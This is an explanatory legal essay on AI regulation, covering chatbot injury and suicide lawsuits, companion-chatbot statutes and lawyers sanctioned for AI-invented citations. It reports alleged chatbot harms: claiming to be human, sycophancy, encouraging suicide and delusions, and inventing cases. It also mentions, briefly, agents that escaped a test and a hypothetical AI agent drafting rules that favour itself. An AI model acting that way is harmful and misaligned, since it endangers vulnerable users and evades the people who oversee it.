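A statute about AI has to define it. Some bills add the word "content" to a list of the outputs an AI system might produce. Other definitions refer to a model's size, or to self-supervised learning, in which a language model learns by filling in words missing from ordinary text. The EU's AI Act combines the training method with the ability to perform a wide range of tasks. Wang and Barocas define generative AI by self-supervision and the lack of a specific task, but they acknowledge awkward cases such as BERT, an earlier language model that learned by self-supervision but does not produce fluent new text.

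Lawmakers also designed many of their tools, such as the audit, for predictive AI. Suppose a company sells software that predicts which tenants will miss their rent. The company trains the software on most of its past records and holds some back. An auditor runs the software on the records the company held back, counts the errors and checks whether they fall more heavily on one racial group. A second auditor who repeats the test should get the same answer.

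A general model has no single task to test. Evaluators typically give it sets of questions, which often have little in common with the work people use it for, and small changes in prompting or fine-tuning can alter the results. A legally required audit of "the AI system" would therefore produce useful evidence about the tenant software but much less about the model. Predictive tools also raised fairly consistent concerns, chiefly about fairness, transparency and privacy. Generative AI adds concerns about copyright, defamation and weapons development, each with its own law and experts.

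A definition can also change what companies build. European legislation on genetically modified organisms covers crops altered with recombinant DNA technology, which joins genetic material from different sources. In response, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones. AI developers could similarly avoid a limit on computing power by getting the same capabilities from less computing. Wang and Barocas attribute the problem more to the precision of the rules than to their naming a technology. A duty to take "reasonable safeguards" with AI would be harder to evade, but companies would know less about what it required.

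### Does general law adapt?

Dickinson, who teaches law at the University of Nebraska, thinks legislatures should usually leave new technology to general law. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that the knowledge a good rule requires is scattered among millions of people, and that some of it does not exist until they have to make a choice. He notes that researchers have studied alcohol for at least a century and still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful. In his view, a statute on generative AI would turn today's guesses into binding rules.

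He also expects large companies to shape those rules. California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in a hurry in 2018 to head off a ballot initiative that a property developer had funded. Industry lobbyists helped soften the text, and big companies could afford compliance more easily than small ones.

His example of a rule that aged badly is the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Congress aimed it at hackers, then extended it in 1996 to almost every computer connected to the internet. Because it punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access", it could be read to cover an employee who checked personal email at work. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021, in a case about a police officer who had searched a licence plate database for personal reasons.

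These examples do not quite support a preference for general law. The California act governs personal information across many industries, so it shows that companies can capture general statutes as well as special ones. The trouble with the computer fraud act came from vague wording applied very broadly, and the courts took 25 years after the 1996 amendment to settle what it meant. Dickinson could fairly reply that judges have less freedom with a statute than with their own case law. But he relies on a statute himself when he argues that the Federal Trade Commission can already deal with manipulative website designs under its power over "unfair or deceptive" practices.

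His claim that general law adapts is convincing for defamation and deceptive selling, where the old rule needs little or no change. It is weaker for accidents whose causes are hard to determine, as he partly concedes. His options for these are to leave losses to private insurance, presume carelessness, impose strict liability or adopt Diamantis's standard. An injured pedestrian might recover nothing from the manufacturer under the first option but would be fully compensated under strict liability. Judges can adapt the law, but nobody can predict which option they will choose. In copyright, *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) found that courts' options ranged from finding no liability to shutting down generative AI completely.

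Critics of general law also say that it adapts too slowly. Wang and Barocas note that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, it may be too widespread to regulate effectively. Dickinson answers that agencies are slow too, because procedural requirements and the threat of lawsuits delay their rules. He is right that a judge can apply an old rule to a new product immediately. But a settled answer takes much longer, and the parties may end the case before there is one, as happened when California dropped its appeal over 23andMe.

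Delay is easier to accept for injuries that are common and limited, because courts learn from each case, although the early victims suffer from the delay. It is a poor approach to irreversible harm. Dickinson's default of allowing innovation to proceed until it demonstrably causes harm does not adequately address that problem.

Solow-Niederman (2026), in *AI and Doctrinal Collapse*, argues that the boundary between privacy law and copyright law, which both govern the data AI companies use, is breaking down. She considers this a bigger issue than speed. OpenAI has argued that its training data was public, so neither law restricted its use, but has refused to disclose the data, saying it is confidential. When newspapers suing it for copyright infringement wanted it to preserve users' conversations as evidence, it objected, citing those users' privacy.

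A collection of public web pages can itself be a trade secret, so OpenAI's first two positions do not strictly contradict each other, but each position it takes benefits the company. Solow-Niederman describes two ways companies exploit the confusion. They buy data from other businesses without involving the people it describes, or they obtain users' broad consent through terms of service. Both favour companies that already have money or users. Dickinson fears that special rules will entrench large companies, but by her account general law is already doing so. Her remedies draw on conflict of laws, the principles courts use when the laws of two places apply to the same dispute, and she does not propose a separate code for AI.

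### Where the genetic analogy fails

Genetic information, such as a BRCA result, has no effect until someone reads it and makes a decision, so a law can restrict how that person uses it, as GINA does for health insurers and employers. The same approach suits an AI system that scores job applicants, because the score is also information that an employer uses. It suits an AI agent much less well. If the agent sends messages or spends money without anyone approving each step, a ban on certain human decisions may not cover the step that caused the harm.

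*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises a more distant possibility, which lawmakers never had to consider when regulating genetic information. An AI agent that helped to write or enforce regulations could favour itself, for example by drafting lenient cryptocurrency rules that made its own transactions easier.

AI also differs from genes in that companies design it. This makes general law more useful for AI, because product liability already applies to people who design things. Nobody designed a person's genes, so there was no manufacturer to hold responsible for them.

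AI may also not follow the path of genetic information, which came to seem less exceptional over time. Alexander and colleagues describe AI systems as more autonomous and unpredictable than ever, so lawmakers cannot assume that the differences will fade with familiarity.

| Feature | Genetic information | AI systems | Strength of the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden content | People rarely know what their genes contain | Developers often cannot explain an output | Weak: a laboratory can read a gene, but the reason for an output may stay unknown |
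| Prediction | Strong for Huntington's disease, weak for most conditions | Scores for tenants, patients or job applicants | Strong for predictive tools |
| Change over time | A stored sample reveals more as science advances | The system itself may change | Partial: the sample stays the same |
| Effects on others | Relatives share the risk | Errors can reach whole populations | Weak: family ties limit the first but not the second |
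| Unclear boundaries | Family history, protein tests, mixed risk scores | Predictive tools, general models, adapted models | Strong |
| Independent action | None | Agents can act without approval of each step | None |
| A responsible maker | None | Developers and the companies that adapt their models | None, which favours product liability for AI |
| Catastrophe | Harm comes from people who misuse the information | Possible through misuse or loss of control | Weak |

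## Injuries from chatbots

Companies design chatbots, so people who believe a chatbot injured them have somebody to sue. In April 2023, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. He mostly chose ones based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of them. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. No state had yet regulated companion chatbots, so she relied on product liability, negligence, wrongful death and Florida's law against deceptive trade practices.

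In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Her ruling therefore shows which legal theories can apply to a chatbot, not whether the chatbot caused the boy's death.

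### From duty to damages

A negligence claim starts with a duty of care, which people in Florida owe when their conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others, as the legal blog AI Laws explains. Garcia alleged that the founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had worried that users would read too much meaning into a machine's words. Conway held that releasing Character.AI despite such known risks was enough to create a duty. The harm that followed was much the same as the harm described in the alleged warning, though developers of general-purpose models may struggle to foresee every use.

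The plaintiff must then show a breach of that duty or, in product liability, a defect. California courts use two tests for a defective design, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, the jury weighs the design's benefits against its risks, taking into account whether a safer design was available and what it would cost. Garcia complained that the characters stuttered, appeared to type and often insisted that they were real people. Until August 2024 the app was rated suitable for children of 12. Under the second test, a jury could consider what users would lose if every character admitted to being software, which is probably very little.

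Plaintiffs can often propose a safer design even though AI models are opaque. They can point to a missing safeguard, such as a rule that ends a conversation about suicide and offers a crisis line, and show that it was feasible without having to explain why the model produced a particular sentence.

Causation is harder, as *Raine v. OpenAI* illustrates. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in the spring of 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had become his suicide coach and had isolated him from his family (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). OpenAI replied that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used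 it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts are untested.

His parents will ordinarily have to show that he would probably have lived if OpenAI had acted properly. Earlier suicidal thoughts do not automatically defeat such a claim, because a defendant can be liable for making an existing danger worse. However, courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions that vary by state. OpenAI could cite the 100 referrals as evidence that a safeguard was working, but a jury might also ask why the conversations continued after the system had detected danger so many times.

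Both sides have an unusually full record to draw on. Families in suicide cases often have to reconstruct a person's last months from memory, whereas a chatbot company may hold every message. This reduces Shavell's problem of victims who cannot trace their injury to its source. But the messages cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Garcia herself says that her son's therapist, who did not know he used Character.AI, blamed his problems on social media.

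Later plaintiffs may have stronger evidence on this point. In October 2026 the family of 15-year-old Mathias Habib sued OpenAI. Tech Justice Law (2026), which helps represent the family, says he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his suicide. If the family can prove this, OpenAI could not rely on earlier risk factors as it does in *Raine*.

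Damages are straightforward in principle when someone has died, because wrongful death law provides for them. In some states, damages are harder to get for people who say a chatbot drove them into delusions but who suffered no physical injury. Mondaq describes a federal case in which a judge dismissed addiction claims against DraftKings, a betting company, because New York product liability law requires physical injury.

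Conway also let Garcia sue Google as a component maker, based on the allegation that Character.AI's model originated at Google and could not have run without Google's specialised computing services. She allowed a further claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character.AI's wrongdoing. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the judge could not yet consider what Google had done to correct problems after 2021. That is a fair criticism of the evidence for Google's knowledge, but the ruling still shows that ordinary rules on component makers can apply to a company that supplied a model and did not run the app.

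No jury will hear that evidence in *Garcia*. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle the case, and the court dismissed it but gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed in principle to settle with other families. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the court filings contain no admission of liability. The families avoided years of litigation, but other plaintiffs and companies lost the chance of an appeals court ruling.

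### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability generally applies to products, such as hairdryers, and not to services, such as haircuts. Conway treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its California filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Courts have divided over whether social media platforms are products. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the coordinated social media cases in Los Angeles, held that the platforms were not products because they are intangible and people use them in very different ways. In a California case against Snapchat, the court called the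 choice between product and service a "false dichotomy". A federal court instead asked whether each disputed feature resembled a product.

The third approach suits chatbots best. An age check or a reminder that the user is talking to a machine works much the same way for everyone, and a court can compare an app with the feature to one without it. Excessive agreement with users, which the plaintiffs call sycophancy, is a harder case. Developers can measure and reduce this tendency, but it harms people only through what the chatbot writes, so a judge cannot neatly separate the defect from the "ideas or expressions" that Conway excluded.

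SCOCAblog argues that courts should extend product liability to platforms because the maker is best placed to prevent the harm and spread its cost. The same argument is reasonable for chatbots. If a court decides that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, an injured person can still sue the provider for negligence. A legislature could settle the matter by stating that software counts as a product, as the European Union has done.

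### Free speech and Section 230

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts have often used it to dismiss claims that a film, song or game led to harm. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech.

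She objected to the company's reasoning, which compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protects, without explaining which features mattered. Games received protection because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music, and the company still had to show how text from a language model was similar.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls Judge Conway's analysis cursory. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she got it wrong. The critics are persuasive about much of what chatbots produce. A reader can learn as much from a chatbot's summary of an election as from a newspaper's, and a government that banned the summary for its political content would be restricting what people may read. But protecting the text as speech would not automatically defeat a claim about a missing age check.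 Conway refused to allow an early appeal on whether chatbot output is speech, and the case settled before the question was answered.

Another defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a forum, the victim can sue the user but generally not the forum. The protection does not cover content that the company helped to create.

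Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that OpenAI cannot use Section 230 because it is the publisher of ChatGPT's output. This is the more natural reading of the law when a chatbot composes a new reply. The defence would be more plausible if the chatbot had only copied a passage from someone else's website. Stan (2026) writes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have already rejected Section 230 for chatbots. However, the leading rejections concern the design of social media, and in May 2026 National Law Review still described the defence as one that AI companies might raise.

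### The cases against OpenAI

The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought together twelve California cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, under the number JCCP 5431. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without adequate testing and designed it to foster dependence by remembering personal details and imitating empathy. Some plaintiffs are relatives of people who died, while others, including Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, sued over their own injuries.

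Coordination lets one judge handle the arguments that all the cases share, which saves money and avoids contradictory rulings. But the February order also paused the cases until the courts had appointed that judge. OpenAI supported the request for coordination. Adam Raine's parents, who had filed the first suit of its kind against the company, opposed it and had to wait with the other plaintiffs. The order decided only how the courts would handle the cases and made no finding about ChatGPT.

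One of the twelve suits concerns Suzanne Adams, aged 83, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. His estate brought a separate federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*. Both suits allege that ChatGPT encouraged his paranoid beliefs, including that his mother was targeting him. Hagens Berman, which represents his estate, contends that ChatGPT did not end the conversations or direct him to professional help, although it took similar precautions on other topics. If true, that would be good evidence that a safeguard was feasible.

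OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because of the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that he saw different questions in the two deaths, because a design that leads a user to harm himself does not necessarily lead him to harm others, and OpenAI might have known of one risk but not the other. The ruling lets both cases continue without deciding whether either claim is sound.

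Victims who never used the chatbot face a further difficulty, because the law does not usually require people to prevent a stranger's crime. After the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, victims and relatives sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman or helped him plan the attack. OpenAI answered one suit by arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports its arguments that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. One victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. The dispute is still pending.

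OpenAI's position is strongest if the gunman asked ordinary questions, such as when a building is busy, without revealing why. A librarian who answered them would not be liable. OpenAI's position is weaker if he described his intentions and the system continued to help. Even then, a court would have to decide whether a company "knows" what a user has typed when no employee has read it. A broad duty to know what users type would require companies to monitor private conversations, with some loss of privacy for users who confide in a chatbot and never hurt anyone.

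The question is easier once a company has received a specific warning. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco court to keep her former boyfriend's ChatGPT account blocked because she feared he would use it to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended the account when it first learned of the situation, a day before she sued. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers copies of his chats (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). Her lawyer said the court had acted in less than one business day. Judges can use general law to prevent harm, but only after somebody has noticed the danger and gone to court.

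### Consumer protection

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint alleges that ChatGPT is dangerous and has contributed to suicides and mass shootings, and it seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated suits, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

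The eight states' main allegation is that OpenAI described its products as safe when they were not. They point to the age ratings it chose for its app, its original non-profit status and a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which they say it did not keep. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. (California's suit of November 2026, over agents that escaped from a test, concerns a different kind of harm.)

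A deception claim avoids much of the dispute over causation in *Raine*. A state usually has to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead consumers, not that it caused a particular death. A state can also act when people suffered small losses or never realised that a statement was false. These are two of the gaps that Shavell identified in private lawsuits.

The approach has disadvantages too. Nine state courts may reach different conclusions about the same statements, and civil penalties may not go to injured people. Deception law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that publishes a detailed safety pledge gives states evidence to use against it, while a more secretive competitor does not. A special rule requiring every developer to publish its safety measures can correct this.

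The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2024 it announced five AI cases. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC needed no new law, because selling a service with unsupported claims is deceptive whatever technology the service uses.

The FTC's case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant that could draft customer reviews, was less conventional. The FTC said that the tool invented details its users had not supplied, which made it easy for them to publish false reviews. An order that became final in December 2024 barred Rytr from offering any service for writing reviews. Two of the five commissioners dissented. A year later, under a new administration, the FTC set the order aside. It concluded that its own complaint had not described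 a violation of the law, and objected to condemning a tool merely because customers might misuse it.

The second decision was better reasoned. A person could use the tool to turn honest notes into a readable review, and the FTC had prohibited that use too. It could instead have pursued people who published fake reviews, or ordered Rytr to stop adding facts. But the reversal is also the clearest example of how discretionary enforcement makes the law less predictable. The statute was the same in both years, and the result changed with the people who applied it. A company planning a similar product in 2025 could not have told from the statute whether the product was legal.

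Discretion also has advantages. The FTC could act on AI marketing without waiting for Congress, and it could correct a mistake within a year. States took much longer to repeal their HIV testing statutes after the reasons for them had weakened. Easterbrook wanted early legal choices to be easy to reverse, and an agency order is. But companies settle many of these cases, so judges seldom examine the agency's theory and other companies learn less about what the law requires. State attorneys general provide some protection against a change of policy in Washington, since they can bring their own cases when the FTC does not.

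In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. The agency can use the answers in later cases, but the inquiry did not require any company to change its product.

### The companion chatbot statutes

California and New York passed special rules for companion chatbots in 2025. New York's law took effect that November. It requires the chatbots to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. The state's attorney general enforces it.

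California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, goes further. An operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also publish its procedure for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must suggest a break at least every three hours during continued use and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must also report annually on crisis referrals.

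These duties closely match the allegations in *Garcia*, whose plaintiff campaigned for the bill. They spare later plaintiffs from having to argue over whether a company should have had a suicide procedure. They also apply before anyone is hurt, so even a small developer that could never pay damages for a death has to publish a procedure.

It is less clear how much harm the duties will prevent. If OpenAI's account of *Raine* is accurate, ChatGPT had already referred Adam Raine for help far more often than a minimal procedure might require. A lonely user may also know that a character is software and still become dependent on it. The special rule requires particular precautions, while a court applying negligence law can consider whether a company should have done more, such as ending the conversation.

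SB 243 defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's "social needs", with exceptions for customer service and some other uses. ChatGPT can write a spreadsheet formula for one person and act as a confidant for another, so companies and plaintiffs can dispute which rules apply to a general assistant. General law doesn't depend on that classification. In October 2026, parents sued OpenAI over the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they allege the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing her medication. A rule requiring suicide referrals and break reminders every three hours would not have addressed that danger.

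SB 243 also lets injured people sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Illinois's genetic privacy act allows at least $2,500, and people have used it to bring large claims over questions that may have harmed nobody. California's smaller sum and its requirement of an actual injury should make such claims less likely, while still giving people a reason to enforce the law.

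California amended general law as well. Under AB 316, also in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the claim. The amendment removes this defense in cases about medical advice, companion apps and autonomous agents, without requiring lawmakers to decide which chatbots are companions.

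### How long the courts take

The litigation over social media shows how slow general law can be. Some of the cases covered by the Los Angeles Superior Court's ruling (2023) date from 2022. In that ruling Judge Kuhl rejected the product claims but allowed negligence claims to continue. In November 2025 she refused the companies' request to end the cases without a trial and selected three for test trials, as Atkins (2025) reports in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. In August Meta settled with state attorneys general.

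| Route | Start | Result | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media cases in Los Angeles | Suits in 2022 | Verdict in March 2026 | More than three years |
| *Garcia* | Suit in October 2024 | Settlement in January 2026 | 15 months |
| FTC case against Rytr | Announcement in September 2024 | Final order in December 2024, withdrawn a year later | 3 months |
| California's SB 243 | Bill in January 2025 | In force in January 2026 | 11 months |

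The table understates the delay for social media, because Instagram launched in 2010 and YouTube in 2005. A child who joined either platform at 13 in its early years was an adult long before the verdict. SB 243 took less time than *Garcia*, even though Garcia sued first.

Part of the delay came from a special statute, Section 230, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to general law. Congress wrote Section 230 in 1996, before any of these platforms existed. The social media companies repeatedly argued that it protected them, and Kuhl had to reject the argument in 2023 and again in 2025. Chatbot plaintiffs may have less trouble with it, and they can also use legal arguments that took the social media plaintiffs years to develop.

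The verdict also affects the dispute over whether chatbots are products. The plaintiff lost her product liability claims but still won, because negligence also covers careless services. OpenAI could therefore persuade a court that ChatGPT is a service and still face a jury over its design. But the plaintiffs would have to prove that the company was careless, and much of the evidence is in its own files. California's special statute, SB 243, makes part of this task easier. Courts often let a jury treat the violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, so if a company ignored SB 243 after January 2026, plaintiffs could use the violation against it in an ordinary injury case.

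## Lawyers, doctors and the duties of professionals

In 2023 two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against the airline Avianca, and their brief cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. One of the fake opinions named a real federal judge as a panel member. When the other side and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, treats the ruling as a landmark.

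Castel could apply Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, without needing a rule about AI. Under Rule 11, anyone who signs a court paper certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Castel's statement that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Lawyers also have professional duties of competence and candour, and the duty of candour forbids them from knowingly making false statements to a court. Judges can also punish abuse of the court process under their inherent powers.

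All these duties fall on the lawyer, so a court need not establish what produced the error. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer could not explain them and said she had not used generative AI to write the section containing them. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that the court never determined where the citations came from. The court struck them out, referred her for possible discipline and repeated that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

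### How courts punish the errors

Penalties often depend on how the lawyer responds once someone notices the problem. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in one brief. The lawyer first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and admitted using AI only when the court asked her directly. The court ordered her to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found the same emphasis on honesty in several other orders.

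Oregon's appeals court fines lawyers $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each invented quotation. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* describes a brief with at least 15 false citations and nine invented quotations, which comes to $16,500. The court reduced the fine to $10,000 because the lawyer had adopted new checking procedures.

| Case | What the lawyers did after the error | Penalty |
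|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, June 2023 | Defended the fake cases and filed fake copies | $5,000, shared with their firm |
| Colorado disciplinary case, November 2023 | Did not alert the court and blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, of which the lawyer served 90 days |
| *Fletcher*, February 2026 | Gave misleading explanations | $2,500 |
| Oregon appeal, March 2026 | Adopted new checking procedures | $10,000 |
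| *Lnu v. Blanche*, June 2026 | Corrected the brief without disclosing AI use or apologising | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from practising before the court |

Some lawyers have paid much more. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case because of one lawyer's false citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a brief in which a dissenting judge of the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, found an "astonishing number" of erroneous citations, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to be careful. Such differences are a drawback of leaving penalties to each court's discretion, and Oregon's schedule of penalties is one way to reduce them.

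### Have sanctions reduced the problem?

By late November 2026, Charlotin's database listed 2,334 decisions worldwide. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

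Some of this decline will probably disappear as he finds more decisions. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. The database held about 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so he must have added more than 200 older decisions since then. The counts for the latest quarters are likely to grow in the same way. Decisions also lag behind filings. The Fifth Circuit issued its order in *Fletcher* about five months after the lawyer filed her brief.

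The trend for American lawyers is less encouraging. Vaquill counted 207 decisions involving them in 2025 and 361 between January and mid-October 2026. But lawyers were also using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. So the number of errors can rise even if each AI-assisted brief becomes less likely to contain one.

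Charlotin's explanation is plausible, but the evidence on the models is mixed. Researchers at Princeton CITP gave several OpenAI models about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that models in the GPT-4o family did much better than their predecessors, but the later GPT-5.1 still invented 6.57% of its citations, a statistically significant worsening. Companies have since released much stronger models, which may account for some of the recent decline.

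Sanctions should work well here by Shavell's criteria. The lawyer's name is on the brief, an opponent can look up a case in minutes, and most lawyers can afford the median penalty, which is $3,000 in Vaquill's figures. Even so, cases multiplied for more than two years after *Mata*, though there might have been more without fines. Bloomberg Law's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* argues that the federal judiciary should publish totals of the sanctions it imposes, because nobody can currently tell whether larger fines deter more.

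The errors are also becoming harder to catch. Elrod notes that they are now often false quotations from real cases. Hicks describes research in which strong models relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points the client did not need to give up. A citation checker will miss such errors because the cases exist. A client may never learn that a better argument was available, so lawsuits and discipline will do less to deter this kind of carelessness.

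### Disclosure orders and the Fifth Circuit's proposal

Some judges began writing their own AI rules within days of the first news reports about *Mata*. Judge Brantley Starr in Texas required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked the result. Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania required lawyers to disclose any use of AI in preparing a filing and to certify that every citation was accurate.

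The Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a rule much like Starr's for lawyers and people representing themselves in all its cases. The court received 13 public comments from judges, professors and practitioners, many of whom called the rule unnecessary because Rule 11 and the corresponding appellate rule already required lawyers to submit accurate information. In 2024 the court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder that lawyers must check their filings.

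The commenters were right that the rule would have added little to lawyers' duties. But it would have raised the question of whether a lawyer had used AI, which the Nebraska court did not have to answer. A lawyer who invented a quotation unaided could truthfully certify that no AI was involved. Under Baylson's order, careful lawyers may have to make a disclosure with almost every filing, because research databases and word processors now include AI features, and judges will soon learn nothing from these disclosures.

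A certificate might still work as a reminder, especially for people who have never read Rule 11, but there is little evidence that it does. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* observes that lawyers kept filing invented cases despite judges' AI orders, ethics opinions and training courses. The Fifth Circuit's decision to rely on existing rules has not obviously worked better. In *Fletcher* it admitted that the problem was "getting worse—not better", but maintained that "the rules we have are well equipped to handle these types of cases". Those statements are compatible if the second means only that judges can punish the errors, but the court had originally concluded that existing rules were also enough to deter them.

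A rule can remind lawyers to check their citations without mentioning AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to court rules that requires verification in filings that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This amendment to general law applies equally whether a chatbot, an intern or the lawyer made the mistake.

### Conclusions from a machine as evidence

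Evidence law has a more serious gap. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who calls an expert must show that the opinion will probably help the court, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably. This test applies only when there is an expert, so a party who submits a program's conclusion without one does not have to meet it.

Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the drafters' example, an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor missed something. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes, in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. He would address this gap through hearsay law, which restricts the use of statements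 made outside court. He thinks existing rules can handle AI's other problems, including forgeries.

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. The text quoted by Law360 exempts the output of "basic scientific instruments", such as a thermometer. The proposal is closer to amended general law than to a special rule, because it extends an old test and does not use the words "artificial intelligence".

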